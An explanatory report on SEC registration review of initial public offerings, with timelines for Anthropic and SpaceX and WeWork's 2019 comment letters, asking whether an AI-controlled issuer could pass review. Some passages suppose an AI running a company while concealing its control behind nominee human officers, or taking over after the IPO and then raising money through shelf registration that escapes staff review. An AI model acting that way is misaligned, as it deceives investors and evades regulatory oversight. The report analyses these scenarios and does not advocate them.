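# SEC registration review as a barrier to public offerings, and whether an AI-controlled issuer could pass it

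## What registration requires and how an offering becomes lawful

A company that wants to sell shares, bonds or other securities to the general public in the United States must normally register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The company, called the issuer in securities law, files a long disclosure document, the registration statement, with audited accounts and waits for the statement to take legal effect. During this time, the issuer usually answers written questions from SEC lawyers and accountants. A company's first public sale of shares under this procedure is its initial public offering, or IPO. Exemptions allow issuers to raise money without registering, chiefly by selling privately to wealthy or institutional investors.

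Congress designed the registration procedure for companies with human managers. No company in which an AI system makes the important decisions is known to have tried to sell shares to the public through it. Any judgement of whether such a company could succeed is therefore an inference from what happened to other issuers. That judgement also depends on the details of the process, which leaves some things to SEC staff, some to auditors and a good deal to the issuer's honesty.

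### The three periods of Section 5

The central rule is Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, codified as *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*. It divides an offering into three periods. The first ends when the issuer files its registration statement, and the second ends at effectiveness, when sales may legally begin.

Before filing, nobody may offer the securities. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, so an enthusiastic interview by a chief executive can count as one if it raises interest in a coming sale. Lawyers call making an offer too early "gun-jumping". However, talks between an issuer and its underwriters (the banks that will sell the securities) are not offers, and an issuer may publish a bare notice that it plans an offering. Section 5(d), which Congress added in 2012, also lets an "emerging growth company" (a newer company below a revenue ceiling) ask large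 professional investors, before or after filing, whether they might buy. A 2019 SEC rule extended this permission to all issuers.

Between filing and effectiveness, an issuer may offer securities but not sell them. It may speak to anyone about them, but a written offer generally must be a prospectus that meets the Act's requirements, which in an IPO means a preliminary prospectus without a final price. Investors can tell the underwriters how many shares they would like but cannot yet commit to buy. Until 1954, the Act barred both offers and sales before effectiveness. That year Congress limited the ban in Section 5(a) to sales and added the present ban on offers before filing. Section 5(c) also bars offers while a public SEC proceeding against a pending registration statement is under way.

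Once the registration statement takes effect, the issuer and its underwriters may sell the securities if the buyer receives a final prospectus no later than the security. The registration covers only the securities specified in the statement. An issuer that later wants to sell more must register those too or find an exemption.

### What Form S-1 contains

Most first-time US issuers register on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, the risks of investing, how the issuer will use the money, the terms of the securities and the underwriters' arrangements. The prospectus also contains the audited financial statements and management's discussion of what drove the results. It names the directors and executive officers, gives their ages, recent careers and pay, and lists the principal owners and the transactions between the company and its insiders. The exhibits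 follow the prospectus: the charter and bylaws, the material contracts, the auditor's consent, and a lawyer's opinion that the issuer has validly authorised the securities.

People have to sign the registration statement. Section 6(a) of the Act requires the signatures of the issuer, its principal executive officer, its principal financial officer, its chief accounting officer and a majority of its board of directors. If the issuer has no board or equivalent, a majority of the persons "having the power of management" must sign instead. Congress thus provided for organisations with unusual structures, but it still assumed that somebody manages them. Those who sign can be personally liable to investors if the document contains a material falsehood, and adding someone's signature without authority is itself a violation.

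### From the first draft to the first sale

An IPO now usually begins with a draft registration statement that the SEC reviews confidentially. The JOBS Act of 2012 gave emerging growth companies this option, and the SEC's staff extended it to other issuers in 2017. The draft should be substantially complete, but the officers need not sign it yet. Submitting it does not count as a filing under Section 5, so the ban on general offers stays in force.

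The draft goes to the Division of Corporation Finance, the part of the SEC that reviews company filings. The SEC's *Division of Corporation Finance*, a directory last updated in July 2026, lists nine industry offices that share this work, including Technology, Finance, Life Sciences and Crypto Assets. An SEC leaflet for small companies explains that the Division assigns a company to an office by the standard code for its line of business. A software company run by an AI system would therefore presumably go to the same reviewers as other software companies.

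Formally, SEC staff select which filings to review, and the agency keeps its selection criteria secret. In *Filing Review Process* (2019), the SEC lists three types of review, which cover the whole filing, only the financial statements, or only a few specific issues. In practice, IPO filings get close attention. Some weeks after the submission, the staff send a first comment letter, a numbered list of questions and requests. A comment may ask the issuer for background information that will help the staff understand a passage, or for rewritten or additional disclosure. The issuer answers each comment in a letter and submits an amended draft, and the staff may then comment on the new text.

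According to the Division's guide, an issuer can often resolve a comment by explaining its position, without changing the filing. An issuer that disagrees with a comment can ask for reconsideration without following a set procedure, and can take the matter up to the Division's director. It can take questions of accounting principle to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant. The exchange continues until no comments are outstanding.

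The issuer must publicly file the registration statement and its earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives present the company to investors. Law professor Alexander Platt emphasizes in Oxford Law Blogs' *Rethinking IPO Bureaucracy* (2025) that investors first see the document after government staff have reviewed it, even though disclosure exists to inform investors. During the roadshow, the underwriters circulate the preliminary prospectus, normally with a price range, and collect indications of how much investors want to buy.

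When the comments are settled and demand looks sufficient, the issuer asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective at a chosen time. Lawyers call this a request for acceleration because of the 20-day rule described below. Rule 461, in the eCFR's *Acceleration of effective date*, requires the managing underwriters to join in the request, and treats the request as confirmation that those who make it know their legal obligations. They can specify the hour if they give notice by the second business day before the chosen day. The rule allows the SEC to refuse in several situations, including when nobody has made a genuine effort to write the prospectus in plain English, or when the SEC is currently investigating the issuer, an underwriter or "a person controlling the issuer". The underwriters' regulator must also have raised no objection to their fees.

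The five commissioners have delegated this decision to the Division's director, so they do not normally vote on it. The director's staff post a notice of effectiveness on EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. Until September 2025, a request for full Commission review from a single commissioner, or from an outsider with a grievance, automatically suspended the decision. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) ended the automatic suspension. The Commission can still suspend a staff decision, but it must now decide case by case, weighing the chance that the disclosure is inadequate against the disruption a suspension would cause. It made the change because sales often begin as soon as a registration statement takes effect, and a suspension then would interrupt trades already under way.

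In a typical IPO, pricing comes last. The issuer and the underwriters agree on the final price within hours of effectiveness, the underwriters confirm sales to investors that evening, and the shares begin trading the next morning. The SEC publishes its comment letters and the issuer's replies no sooner than 20 business days after it declares the registration statement effective, so IPO buyers do not have them when they invest. Anyone can later use them to reconstruct what the staff asked and what the issuer changed.

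### The 20-day rule and the delaying amendment

In principle, an issuer could skip most of these steps. Under Section 8(a) of the Act, a registration statement takes effect automatically on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the SEC decides. The SEC does not have to approve the statement or even read it. If the issuer amends the statement before it takes effect, the 20 days restart from the date of the amendment, unless the SEC consented to the amendment or ordered it.

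Issuers use that restart to keep their registration statements from becoming effective automatically after 20 days. SEC Rule 473 supplies a standard paragraph, called the delaying amendment, for the front of the registration statement. Under the rule's text, as given in LegalFix's *Delaying amendments*, the paragraph counts as an amendment filed on whatever dates are necessary to delay effectiveness, so the 20 days keep restarting. This continues until the issuer files a further amendment that lets the 20 days run or the SEC declares the statement effective on a date it chooses. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *U.S. SEC Reverses Prohibition on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* that the "vast majority" of issuers include this indefinite delay and then seek acceleration.

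It may seem odd that issuers volunteer for an open-ended wait when the statute offers them a fixed one. Much of the explanation is the price. Underwriters want to set it at the last moment, in the light of that day's market and of the orders they have collected. Rule 430A allows this, by letting an issuer leave the price out of the registration statement and add it afterwards, but the rule by its terms applies only to a statement that the SEC "declares" effective. An issuer that relied on the 20 days would ordinarily have to put the price in the filing and hope that it still made sense nearly three weeks later. If the market moved and the issuer amended the price, the 20 days would start again. (The SEC's staff relaxed the point during the government shutdown of 2025.)

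Unanswered staff comments are the other deterrent. An issuer can withdraw its delaying amendment while the staff still have questions, and Section 8(a) does not stop the registration statement from taking effect. But a comment letter is written notice of a possible defect. An issuer that sells securities without resolving it risks investor lawsuits and a stop order, by which the SEC suspends a false or incomplete registration statement. *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs*, from the law firm Olshan, quotes the staff's warning that companies should make the necessary changes before they remove the delaying amendment. Underwriters also face liability, so they have good reason to insist on those changes.

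The review process is therefore voluntary in law but close to compulsory in practice. The staff have no general power to hold up a registration statement simply by leaving their questions open. But they can decline to accelerate its effective date, and that is usually enough to hold up an issuer that needs to sell on a chosen day at a current price.

### How comment letters became the normal route

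The Securities Act, as passed in 1933, did not provide for comment letters. Platt traced their history in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (2024) and summarised it in *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter to the SEC. According to Platt, the drafters expected registration statements to take effect after 20 days unless the agency brought a formal action to block them. The officials administering the new system found this awkward and began writing informally to issuers about problems in their filings.

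Section 8 suggests why a letter was attractive. To refuse effectiveness to a statement that is defective on its face, the SEC must give notice within ten days of the filing and offer a hearing within ten days after that. This is a lot of procedure for a muddled paragraph or a missing table. A letter takes little work and lets the issuer fix the fault itself. In August 1940 Congress rewrote Section 8(a) to let the SEC bring the effective date forward, a change Platt describes as ratification of the staff's practice. The staff could then offer an earlier effective date in return for a satisfactory reply.

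Platt thinks the early arrangement made sense at the time. Issuers had few advisers who understood the new rules, so talking to the staff was the best way to learn them. Investors seldom sued, and he counts only 32 cases between 1933 and 1951 under Section 11, the Act's main liability provision. Most buyers of new issues were ordinary people, and companies had few other ways to raise large sums. He argues that all of this has since changed and that the SEC should abolish staff review of IPOs, or at least let issuers opt out. The SEC could allow opting out by changing a couple of words in Rule 430A, so that an issuer could omit the price however its statement took effect.

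His letter is advocacy, and defenders of review would give more weight to the problems it catches or deters. But the history holds whether or not one accepts his recommendation, and it matters for any unusual issuer. The back-and-forth with the staff developed as a habit between the SEC and the companies it dealt with. Neither side is required to follow it, and the automatic route that Congress enacted in 1933 is still in the statute.

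In May 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said he had asked the staff for recommendations on modernising IPOs, including the limits on what companies may say before an offering (*Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization*, 2026). The staff held a public event on the subject on 13 July, and the SEC's *IPO Modernization* (2026) comment file contains the transcript and the letters from Platt and others.

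### Disclosure review and approval on the merits

SEC staff check whether an issuer has disclosed what the rules require, not whether its securities are worth buying. According to the SEC's guide to the process, the Division "does not evaluate the merits of any transaction", and its review does not guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate. A company with no revenue, large losses and an implausible plan can register if it describes all three properly. The Act forbids issuers from telling investors that effectiveness amounts to SEC approval.

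Platt complains that the distinction gets lost. Because the staff review a filing before the public sees it, people come to think the SEC approves offerings the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He argues that the staff have at times encouraged this idea by using review to press for substantive changes. Section 8(a) gives them some room to do so, because the SEC must consider "the public interest and the protection of investors", as well as the adequacy of the information, when it decides whether to accelerate a registration statement's effectiveness.

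A long dispute over arbitration shows how much those words could matter. In January 2012 the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm preparing its IPO, filed terms that would have sent investors' securities claims to private arbitrators instead of the courts. The terms concerned the rights attached to the securities, and Carlyle had disclosed them, but the SEC's staff objected and Carlyle dropped them before going public. The SEC reversed its position in September 2025. In *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025), it announced that such terms would no longer affect acceleration and that the staff would look at whether the issuer had disclosed them adequately. It described the Section 8(a) criteria as primarily concerned with disclosure, and cited court decisions that confine "public interest" to matters Congress assigned to the agency.

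The 2025 statement somewhat helps an issuer with unusual management. It makes it harder for the staff to refuse acceleration merely because they dislike how a company governs itself. The staff can still ask for as much explanation as they think investors need, and they could keep asking for a long time about an arrangement that no prospectus has described before. A later Commission could also withdraw the statement.

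Some US states, unlike the SEC, judge an offering's merit. Their securities statutes, known as blue sky laws, let officials reject an offering they consider unfair to buyers. Federal law already exempts shares listed on the major exchanges from state registration, so the burden falls mainly on smaller, unlisted issuers. On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed to override state registration for every federally registered offering, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026). The comment period closed on 27 July, and adoption is still uncertain.

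### What would count as an AI-controlled issuer

In an AI-controlled issuer, an AI system makes the important decisions, such as what the company sells, whom it hires, how it spends its money and when it raises more. Many companies use AI systems to draft documents, forecast sales or screen job applicants, but this does not make them AI-controlled. Control is a matter of degree. Directors who regularly examine the system's proposals and reject some of them are in control, but if they carry out whatever it produces, the system controls the company regardless of their titles.

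SEC rules similarly define control between people as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through share ownership, by contract or by any other means, so a person can control an issuer without holding office in it. An AI system fits that description of power quite well, but the Act imposes its duties on "persons". The statutory definition of a person covers individuals, companies, partnerships, trusts, other organisations and governments, and does not list software.

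An AI-controlled issuer could disclose in its registration statement that an AI system runs the company, or conceal it. If the issuer disclosed it, people would still have to sign the statement under Section 6(a), and would take on personal liability for a document about decisions they had not made. The SEC's staff could then ask who can overrule the system, who maintains it, and what happens to the business if it fails.

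In the hidden form, the registration statement lists ordinary human officers who in fact follow the system's instructions. They would be nominee officers, people who lend their names to a company that an undisclosed party directs, in this case a machine. The staff would see a conventional management section that gave them no reason to ask questions. The omission would almost certainly be material, since few investors would consider it minor, so the registration statement would be false from the start. It would still take effect like any other, because falsity alone does not prevent that, but it would remain exposed to a stop order and lawsuits for as long as the truth might come out.

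Whether either form could get through registration depends on two things the statute does not settle. The first is how long the process takes, from the first draft to the declaration of effectiveness, because an issuer that needs money may not survive a long review. The second is whether the staff, the auditors and the underwriters check who actually runs a company or mostly check that its registration statement is internally consistent.

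## How long review takes: Anthropic's 2026 filing against the averages

A first-time issuer usually spends several months between its first draft and its first sale. SEC staff review takes up only part of that time, because the issuer also spends time writing replies, waiting out fixed notice periods, and choosing when to sell. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went from first draft to first sale in 170 days. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, had finished five months earlier, after 73 days. Although Anthropic sells AI systems, people run it, so its filing shows how the process works for an ordinary, though enormous, company.

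### Anthropic's dates

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on Form S-1. It gave no share count or price, and said only that it would have the option to go public after the SEC's review, depending on market conditions. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic races rival OpenAI to Wall Street with confidential IPO filing* cited a New York Times report that the listing could come as soon as the fall.

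Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October, 147 days after the draft. On 18 November, 23 days later, the SEC declared the statement effective and Anthropic priced its shares at $83. Trading began the next day. Anthropic closed the offering on 20 November, after the underwriters exercised their option to buy extra shares in full, bringing the total sold to about $93.5 billion.

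The rules largely explain the last 23 days. Because of the 15-day notice period, Anthropic could not start presenting to investors before 10 November. That left eight days for the roadshow, which is not long for one of the largest offerings in history.

The 147 confidential days are harder to divide because the staff's comment letters to Anthropic will not become public before mid-December 2026. Until then, the best evidence is what unnamed people told reporters about the company's plans. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic IPO launch shifts toward mid-October*, Anthropic planned to publish its prospectus in early September, then moved the date to late September. It still had to finalise a $15 billion credit facility and meet with analysts. The newspaper said companies often adjust their schedules because of regulatory reviews, so the staff may have contributed to this first delay.

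The second delay looks like the company's choice. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had moved its listing from October to November. Financial advisers said the extra time would let it show third-quarter results, after its rival OpenAI had released a new model. A source told the Journal that Anthropic had chosen the new date before a public argument about AI safety broke out that month.

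If these reports are right, about 14 of the 21 weeks before the public filing had passed by the date Anthropic first planned to publish. The first delay, which is unexplained, added about three weeks, and the decision to wait for better numbers added roughly four more. The staff's questions could have occupied most of the first 14 weeks or only some of them. However, a company that expects to publish in early September probably does not expect its remaining exchanges with the staff to delay it for long.

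### SpaceX's dates

SpaceX moved much faster through the confidential stage. It submitted its first draft, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 30 March. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) reconstructs the rest from the comment letters, which the SEC released on 13 July. The review ran to four rounds. The staff sent their first letter on 24 April, and SpaceX submitted a second draft 13 days later, on 7 May. It filed publicly on 20 May (National Law Review).

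| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 30 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| First comment letter | 24 April (day 25) | Not yet public |
| Public Form S-1 | 20 May (day 51) | 26 October (day 147) |
| Earliest permitted roadshow | 4 June (day 66) | 10 November (day 162) |
| Pricing | 11 June (day 73) | 18 November (day 170) |
| First trading | 12 June (day 74) | 19 November (day 171) |

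The two companies took 22 and 23 days to go from public filing to pricing. Almost all the difference in their timelines came from the confidential stage, when an issuer can wait without the public seeing its accounts.

SpaceX also had a fixed target from the start. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) reported on 1 April that the draft put the company on track for a June listing. The Business Times' *SpaceX seeks US$75 billion in record IPO to fund AI, launch* (2026) reported that the deal terms on 3 June set the sale for 11 June. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering because of what she called "troubling gaps" in the company's books, but SpaceX kept to its timetable.

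The staff finished reviewing SpaceX, a very large and complicated issuer, in 73 days. Anthropic's review may have taken longer, since the two companies have different businesses and accounts, but SpaceX's example makes it less likely that the staff needed anything close to 147 days.

### What the published averages measure

Several published figures describe how long review takes, and they differ partly because they start and stop the clock in different places.

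According to *Initial Public Offerings*, by the accounting firm Deloitte, SEC staff generally send their first comments within 27 calendar days and typically send later ones within two weeks. These figures exclude the time an issuer needs to answer, which can be considerable when a question requires new accounting work.

In his letter to the SEC, Platt concluded from earlier studies that staff review adds four or five months to the average IPO. Law firm memos he gathered put the time needed to draft a registration statement at between one month and ten weeks. By his estimate, an issuer spends about twice as long in review as it spent writing the document. Platt is arguing a case, so his estimate is worth checking independently, and the worked example below does this using Deloitte's response times.

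Platt's average may also include delays that issuers chose. He describes companies that look for a buyer during review, because a nearly finished IPO gives them more leverage in negotiations. Such a company may be in no hurry to answer the staff, and the delay would still count towards the time between its first draft and its offering.

McKenna and Usvyatsky had earlier compared SpaceX with an 88-day average from a 2013 study by the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald. Given the study's publication date, that average mostly reflects offerings from before the JOBS Act. Platt cites studies that found longer reviews under the Act, so 88 days is probably too low for an issuer today. McKenna and Usvyatsky also cite a timeline from the law firm Orrick, which looks longer than one starting with the first draft because it includes a 30-day consultation with the SEC beforehand.

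Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports that the average review took 48 days between 2019 and 2023, rising to 54 days in the latest year, and that about 77 percent finished within 60 days. This average is the figure most likely to mislead, because it covers reviews of all kinds, including routine checks of annual reports from companies that are already public. It also leaves out the staff's first reading of the document, since Deloitte counts from the first comment letter to the letter that closes the review.

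Adding 27 days for that first reading to the 48 days would still not give an estimate for IPOs, because IPO reviews involve more comment letters. The reviews in Deloitte's sample averaged about 1.4 letters, and over 90 percent ended after one or two. McKenna and Usvyatsky cite an average of three to five letters for IPOs between 2016 and early 2018, and Platt puts the number at four to six.

None of these figures is the median time from first draft to effectiveness for offerings in 2025 or 2026, so the individual cases are more informative about recent offerings than the averages are. SpaceX and Anthropic, however, are both far larger than the usual issuer.

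### A four-round review with dates

The response times Deloitte reports can be used to work out a plausible calendar. Suppose a company whose financial year ends in December submits its first draft on Tuesday 2 March 2027, with audited accounts for 2026. SEC staff take the full 27 days to send their first letter and 14 days for each later step. The company takes two weeks to answer the first letter, about as long as SpaceX took, and one week to answer each later one.

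| Date in 2027 | Step | Days since first draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Issuer submits its first draft | 0 |
| 29 March | Staff send first comment letter | 27 |
| 12 April | Issuer replies and amends the draft | 41 |
| 26 April | Staff send second letter | 55 |
| 3 May | Issuer replies | 62 |
| 17 May | Staff send third letter | 76 |
| 24 May | Issuer replies and files publicly | 83 |
| 7 June | Staff send fourth letter | 97 |
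| 14 June | Issuer replies | 104 |
| 28 June | Staff have no further comments | 118 |
| 8 July | Effectiveness and pricing | 128 |

The staff hold the document for 83 of the 128 days, the issuer holds it for 35, and the roadshow takes the last ten. The 15-day notice period adds no time here because it runs while the staff are working on their fourth letter.

The staff clear the document after 118 days, just under four months, close to the lower end of Platt's estimate. Drafting takes one month to ten weeks before that, so the company would need between five and six and a half months from the day its lawyers start writing. Auditing can add to this. Deloitte notes that auditors of an IPO must follow the standards of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, instead of those for private companies, so they will need to carry out extra procedures and write a new report.

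SpaceX fitted four rounds into much less time than the calendar above allows. After its second draft on 7 May, only 35 days remained before pricing. Three more letters at 14 days each would have taken 42 days, even if SpaceX had answered each immediately, so the staff must have replied in under two weeks at least once. Two weeks is closer to a usual maximum than to a fixed interval, and an issuer with prompt lawyers and a patient reviewer could finish several weeks sooner.

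### What makes a review longer

An unfamiliar business may lengthen the review. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, submitted its first draft on 9 October 2020, according to McKenna and Usvyatsky. The staff's first letter came 59 days later, more than twice the usual interval. The SEC posted the notice of effectiveness on 1 April 2021, 174 days after the draft and four days longer than Anthropic waited. Coinbase listed its existing shares directly on an exchange, without the usual sale through underwriters, but it still had to register them. One case cannot prove that the novelty of the business caused the wait, but the staff had never reviewed a company quite like Coinbase and had many questions.

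Disagreements also take time, especially about accounting. An issuer that objects to a comment instead of changing the text has to explain why, and may get another question in the next letter. According to the National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*, SpaceX persuaded the staff that it could report its AI business as a single segment, and won an argument over how to describe its user numbers, a point the staff had pressed repeatedly. SpaceX could resist and still meet its June date, but a small issuer with less money might find it cheaper to give in.

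Long reviews can also grow longer because the accounts go out of date. Deloitte explains that the latest balance sheet in an IPO filing generally must not be more than 134 days old, either when the issuer files or when the statement takes effect. After that, the issuer has to add newer figures, which its accountants must prepare and the staff may review. In the example above, the 2026 accounts go out of date on 14 May, so the company must include first-quarter figures when it files on 24 May. These remain current until 12 August.

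This rule applied to Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported that the October prospectus gave results for the first six months of the year. Those figures expired on 11 November, so the company could have used them for a sale around the end of October but not for one on 18 November. Moran's (2026) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* describes the updated filing, which contained results to 30 September. Once the company had chosen a mid-November date, the rules required the third-quarter figures that it wanted to show anyway.

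The end of the financial year is a harder barrier. An issuer may use third-quarter accounts only until the 45th day after its year ends, which for most companies is 14 February. After that, it needs audited accounts for the full year. A company that hoped to sell shares in January but is still answering SEC comments in mid-February may have to wait for its auditor to finish the full-year audit.

Finally, an issuer can clear every SEC comment and still find that share prices have fallen or that investors have lost interest in its industry. Platt argues that review increases this risk because the extra months can cause a company to miss a favourable moment. He quotes Melanie Neary, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, who told an SEC roundtable in June 2025 that the process "can be unpredictable in terms of timing". Companies also delay offerings for reasons unrelated to the SEC or the market. OpenAI's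 chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay of the company's IPO to safety concerns, according to Business Today.

An AI-controlled issuer would probably face a longer review if it disclosed that an AI was in charge. The staff would have no earlier prospectus to compare it with, so Coinbase's 174 days would probably be a better guide than SpaceX's 73. If the issuer concealed the AI's control, its review would probably take no longer than usual. These estimates are inferences from other companies' dates.

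### How much time AI drafting could save

An AI-controlled issuer would presumably write its own registration statement, and many other issuers can already use AI for part of the work. A language model can produce a long document in hours, which would shorten the stage before the first submission. The issuer would still need audited accounts, and the underwriters and the people who sign the statement would want time to check it.

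An issuer can save less time after the first submission. In the four-round example, the issuer spends 35 days on its replies. If it answered each of the four letters in one day, it would save 31 days and reach the market after 97 days instead of 128. The SEC staff's 83 days would not change, because they depend on how quickly people read.

The issuer could shorten the staff's part only by giving them less to ask about. In the example, each later round takes three weeks, so avoiding one with a better first draft would save more than half as much time as answering every letter overnight. An AI system could help by comparing the draft with the SEC's rules and thousands of published comment letters. But good drafting prevents only some comments. SpaceX had every reason to hire excellent lawyers and still went through four rounds, partly because the staff disagreed with its judgement on questions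 that no rule fully settles. A quickly generated draft might even attract more comments if it contained errors that a slower team would have caught.

The SEC could also speed up its part of the process by using AI or by reviewing less. Platt suggests that the staff could decide at the start whether a filing will get a full review, a limited review or none. A company selected for no review would save most of the 118 days in the example. The staff would be unlikely to select a company that had disclosed that an AI system ran it.

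### Why a second raise is faster

A company that has been public for some time can usually raise more money without repeating this process. It can use shelf registration, which means registering securities once and selling them in portions later, when it needs the money or the price is good. The usual form is S-3, which is much shorter than Form S-1 because the company can refer investors to the annual and quarterly reports it has already filed.

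According to the National Law Review, a public company must currently have been filing reports for 12 months before it can use Form S-3. To sell an unlimited amount, it also needs a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) of at least $75 million. Below that level, it may generally sell no more than a third of its float in any 12 months, a limit lawyers call the "baby shelf".

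A "well-known seasoned issuer" can file a shelf registration that takes effect immediately, without staff review. To qualify, a company must meet the conditions for Form S-3 and have either a float of at least $700 million or a large enough record of registered debt sales. If Anthropic files its reports on time, it should qualify around the end of 2027. It could then register new shares and start selling them on the same day, compared with the 170 days it needed the first time.

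During its first year, a newly public company has to register on Form S-1 again or find an exemption to sell more securities. SpaceX was still too new to use Form S-3 on 22 June, ten days after its shares began trading, when it offered bonds to help repay a bridge loan, according to CNA's *SpaceX turns to bond market to raise capital, reports $100.8 billion cash*. Large companies commonly sell bonds privately to institutions, without registration, and a sale so soon after an IPO would fit that pattern.

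The SEC's proposal of 19 May 2026 would override state registration and open shelf registration to many more companies. It would abolish the 12-month wait, the $75 million test and the baby shelf limit, so a company could use Form S-3 almost as soon as it went public. The company would have to file its reports on time, but the SEC would forgive one report a year filed up to seven days late. Shell companies, which have little or no business of their own, and issuers of penny stocks would remain excluded, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offerings and Reporting Framework* (2026).

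Shelf registration that takes effect immediately would remain slightly harder to get than ordinary Form S-3 registration. The SEC would offer it to any exchange-listed company, whatever its size, that qualified for Form S-3 and had been reporting for at least 12 months. A company that had just gone public could file an ordinary Form S-3 but would have to wait for the SEC to declare it effective. The proposal would also make delayed effectiveness the default for registration statements, so issuers would no longer need to include the standard delaying paragraph.

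The SEC has not adopted the proposal. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (23 November 2026), the law firm A&O Shearman described it as still pending and expected final rules in early 2027. The firm cites the SEC's estimate that the change would increase the number of companies eligible for shelf registration by more than 60 percent, and warns that a later administration could reverse the reforms.

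Even under the present rules, an AI-controlled company could use shelf registration to avoid the problem of novelty. It could go public with human managers, let an AI system take over its decisions some years later, and then raise money through a shelf registration that takes effect without review. It would have to disclose the change in its regular reports, and SEC staff could question those reports, but they could no longer delay its first sale while they waited for an answer.

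## What the staff ask: WeWork's 2019 comment letters and the research on review

In August and September 2019, SEC staff sent two comment letters to WeWork, an office-rental company that was trying to go public. WeWork abandoned the offering before fully responding. The surviving correspondence shows what reviewers look for in a contested filing, how an issuer can push back, and which facts the staff accept without checking.

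WeWork's parent, The We Company, leased buildings for years at a time, fitted them out as shared offices and sold memberships that lasted less than two years on average. It submitted its first draft registration statement confidentially in December 2018 and filed publicly on 14 August 2019. The SEC staff sent a letter with 37 numbered comments on 30 August and another with 13 on 11 September.

The SEC normally publishes comment letters only after a registration statement takes effect, and WeWork's never did. A reporter obtained 58 pages of the correspondence under freedom of information law after the SEC refused the request and lost an appeal, according to Business Insider's *WeWork convinced a skeptical SEC to let it use a wonky metric*. The pages contain both staff letters and the replies from WeWork's two law firms, Skadden (2019) and Cravath. They leave out the exchanges over the confidential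 drafts, and the SEC blacked out three of the 37 comments.

### The dispute over contribution margin

WeWork lost $904 million in the first half of 2019 under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. Its prospectus also featured a measure the company had devised, "contribution margin", which was positive. WeWork calculated it by subtracting the cost of running its open locations from its membership and service revenue. It excluded head-office costs, marketing, depreciation and the cost of buildings that had not opened yet. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Flags Cash-Flow Measure That Made WeWork Look Profitable* (2019) notes that Lyft and Peloton promoted similar figures.

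The staff objected mainly to how WeWork counted rent. Suppose a tenant signs a ten-year lease at $100,000 a month and gets the first year free. It will pay $10.8 million in total. GAAP spreads this evenly over 120 months, so the accounts show a cost of $90,000 every month, including the free ones. WeWork published one version of its measure with this "straight-line" cost and another that removed the non-cash part. In the second version, this tenant would show no rent cost in its first year.

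The choice made a large difference because most of WeWork's leases were still in their first half. In the first six months of 2019, WeWork had $1,349 million of membership and service revenue and $1,233 million of location costs. After it excluded $26 million of share-based pay from those costs, its margin was $142 million, or about 10 percent of revenue. Excluding non-cash rent as well raised the margin by $198 million to $340 million, or 25 percent.

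On 30 August, the staff told WeWork to remove the measure from the whole document, and gave four reasons:

- WeWork was ignoring the accounting standard for leases and leaving out a material part of its main cost.
- Some buildings would show revenue with no rent against it. Free rent lasted nine months on average, but a building could start earning five months after WeWork took possession.
- WeWork removed the straight-line cost but kept the benefit of landlords' contributions to fitting out the space.
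- It described the result as a kind of gross profit without showing gross profit under GAAP.

John White of Cravath, who had once run the SEC division he was writing to, replied on 4 September. He argued that whether a measure is misleading is a legal question, and that the rules require the staff to consider the explanations printed around the measure. He wrote that free rent hardly mattered, because mature locations and newer ones both had a 24 percent margin in the second quarter. WeWork regarded landlords' contributions as financing that it could have replaced with a loan. It did stop using the term "gross profit".

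White also offered a compromise in which WeWork would drop the more flattering version and keep the one that included straight-line rent, with the size of the rent adjustment printed next to it. On 11 September, the staff stopped asking WeWork to remove the measure completely. They asked it to rename the measure to show that it described individual locations, to take the rent adjustment out of its bar charts, and either to delete the percentages or to give GAAP figures equal prominence.

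The measure stayed in the prospectus until WeWork cancelled the offering, which Business Insider presents as a victory for the company. But WeWork had offered to give up more than half of the margin it was reporting, and by October it was using the name "location contribution margin" and including straight-line rent. Patrick Gilmore, a senior SEC accountant, was still unhappy in December. Discussing an unnamed subleasing company at a conference, he said that if a measure takes so much explaining, "you probably want to rethink that measure".

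### Forecasts, leases and contradictions

Most of the other comments raised smaller issues. The staff asked WeWork to balance optimistic statements with unfavorable facts and to explain figures that looked unrealistic. They also questioned the relevance of a photograph from a Pride parade. The table shows how six of these comments developed.

| Staff comment, 30 August | WeWork's answer | Staff response, 11 September |
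|---|---|---|
| A chart seemed to show locations breaking even before they opened; say how many mature locations are profitable | Removed the chart and revised the text | Asked again for the number or percentage |
| Give $33.9 billion of lease commitments the same prominence as the backlog of contracted revenue | Removed the backlog from the summary | Asked again for the lease commitments |
| Highlight that a new credit facility depends on the IPO raising at least $3 billion | Removed the facility from the summary | Asked WeWork to put it back, with the condition |
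| Explain why 100 percent occupancy is a realistic assumption | Removed the illustration that used it | None |
| Justify counting 724,000 potential desks in buildings with no signed lease | Added an estimate based on its past success in opening locations | None |
| Disclose that free rent is less common in the regions WeWork is entering | Said it had seen no such trend | Pointed out that another page said the opposite |

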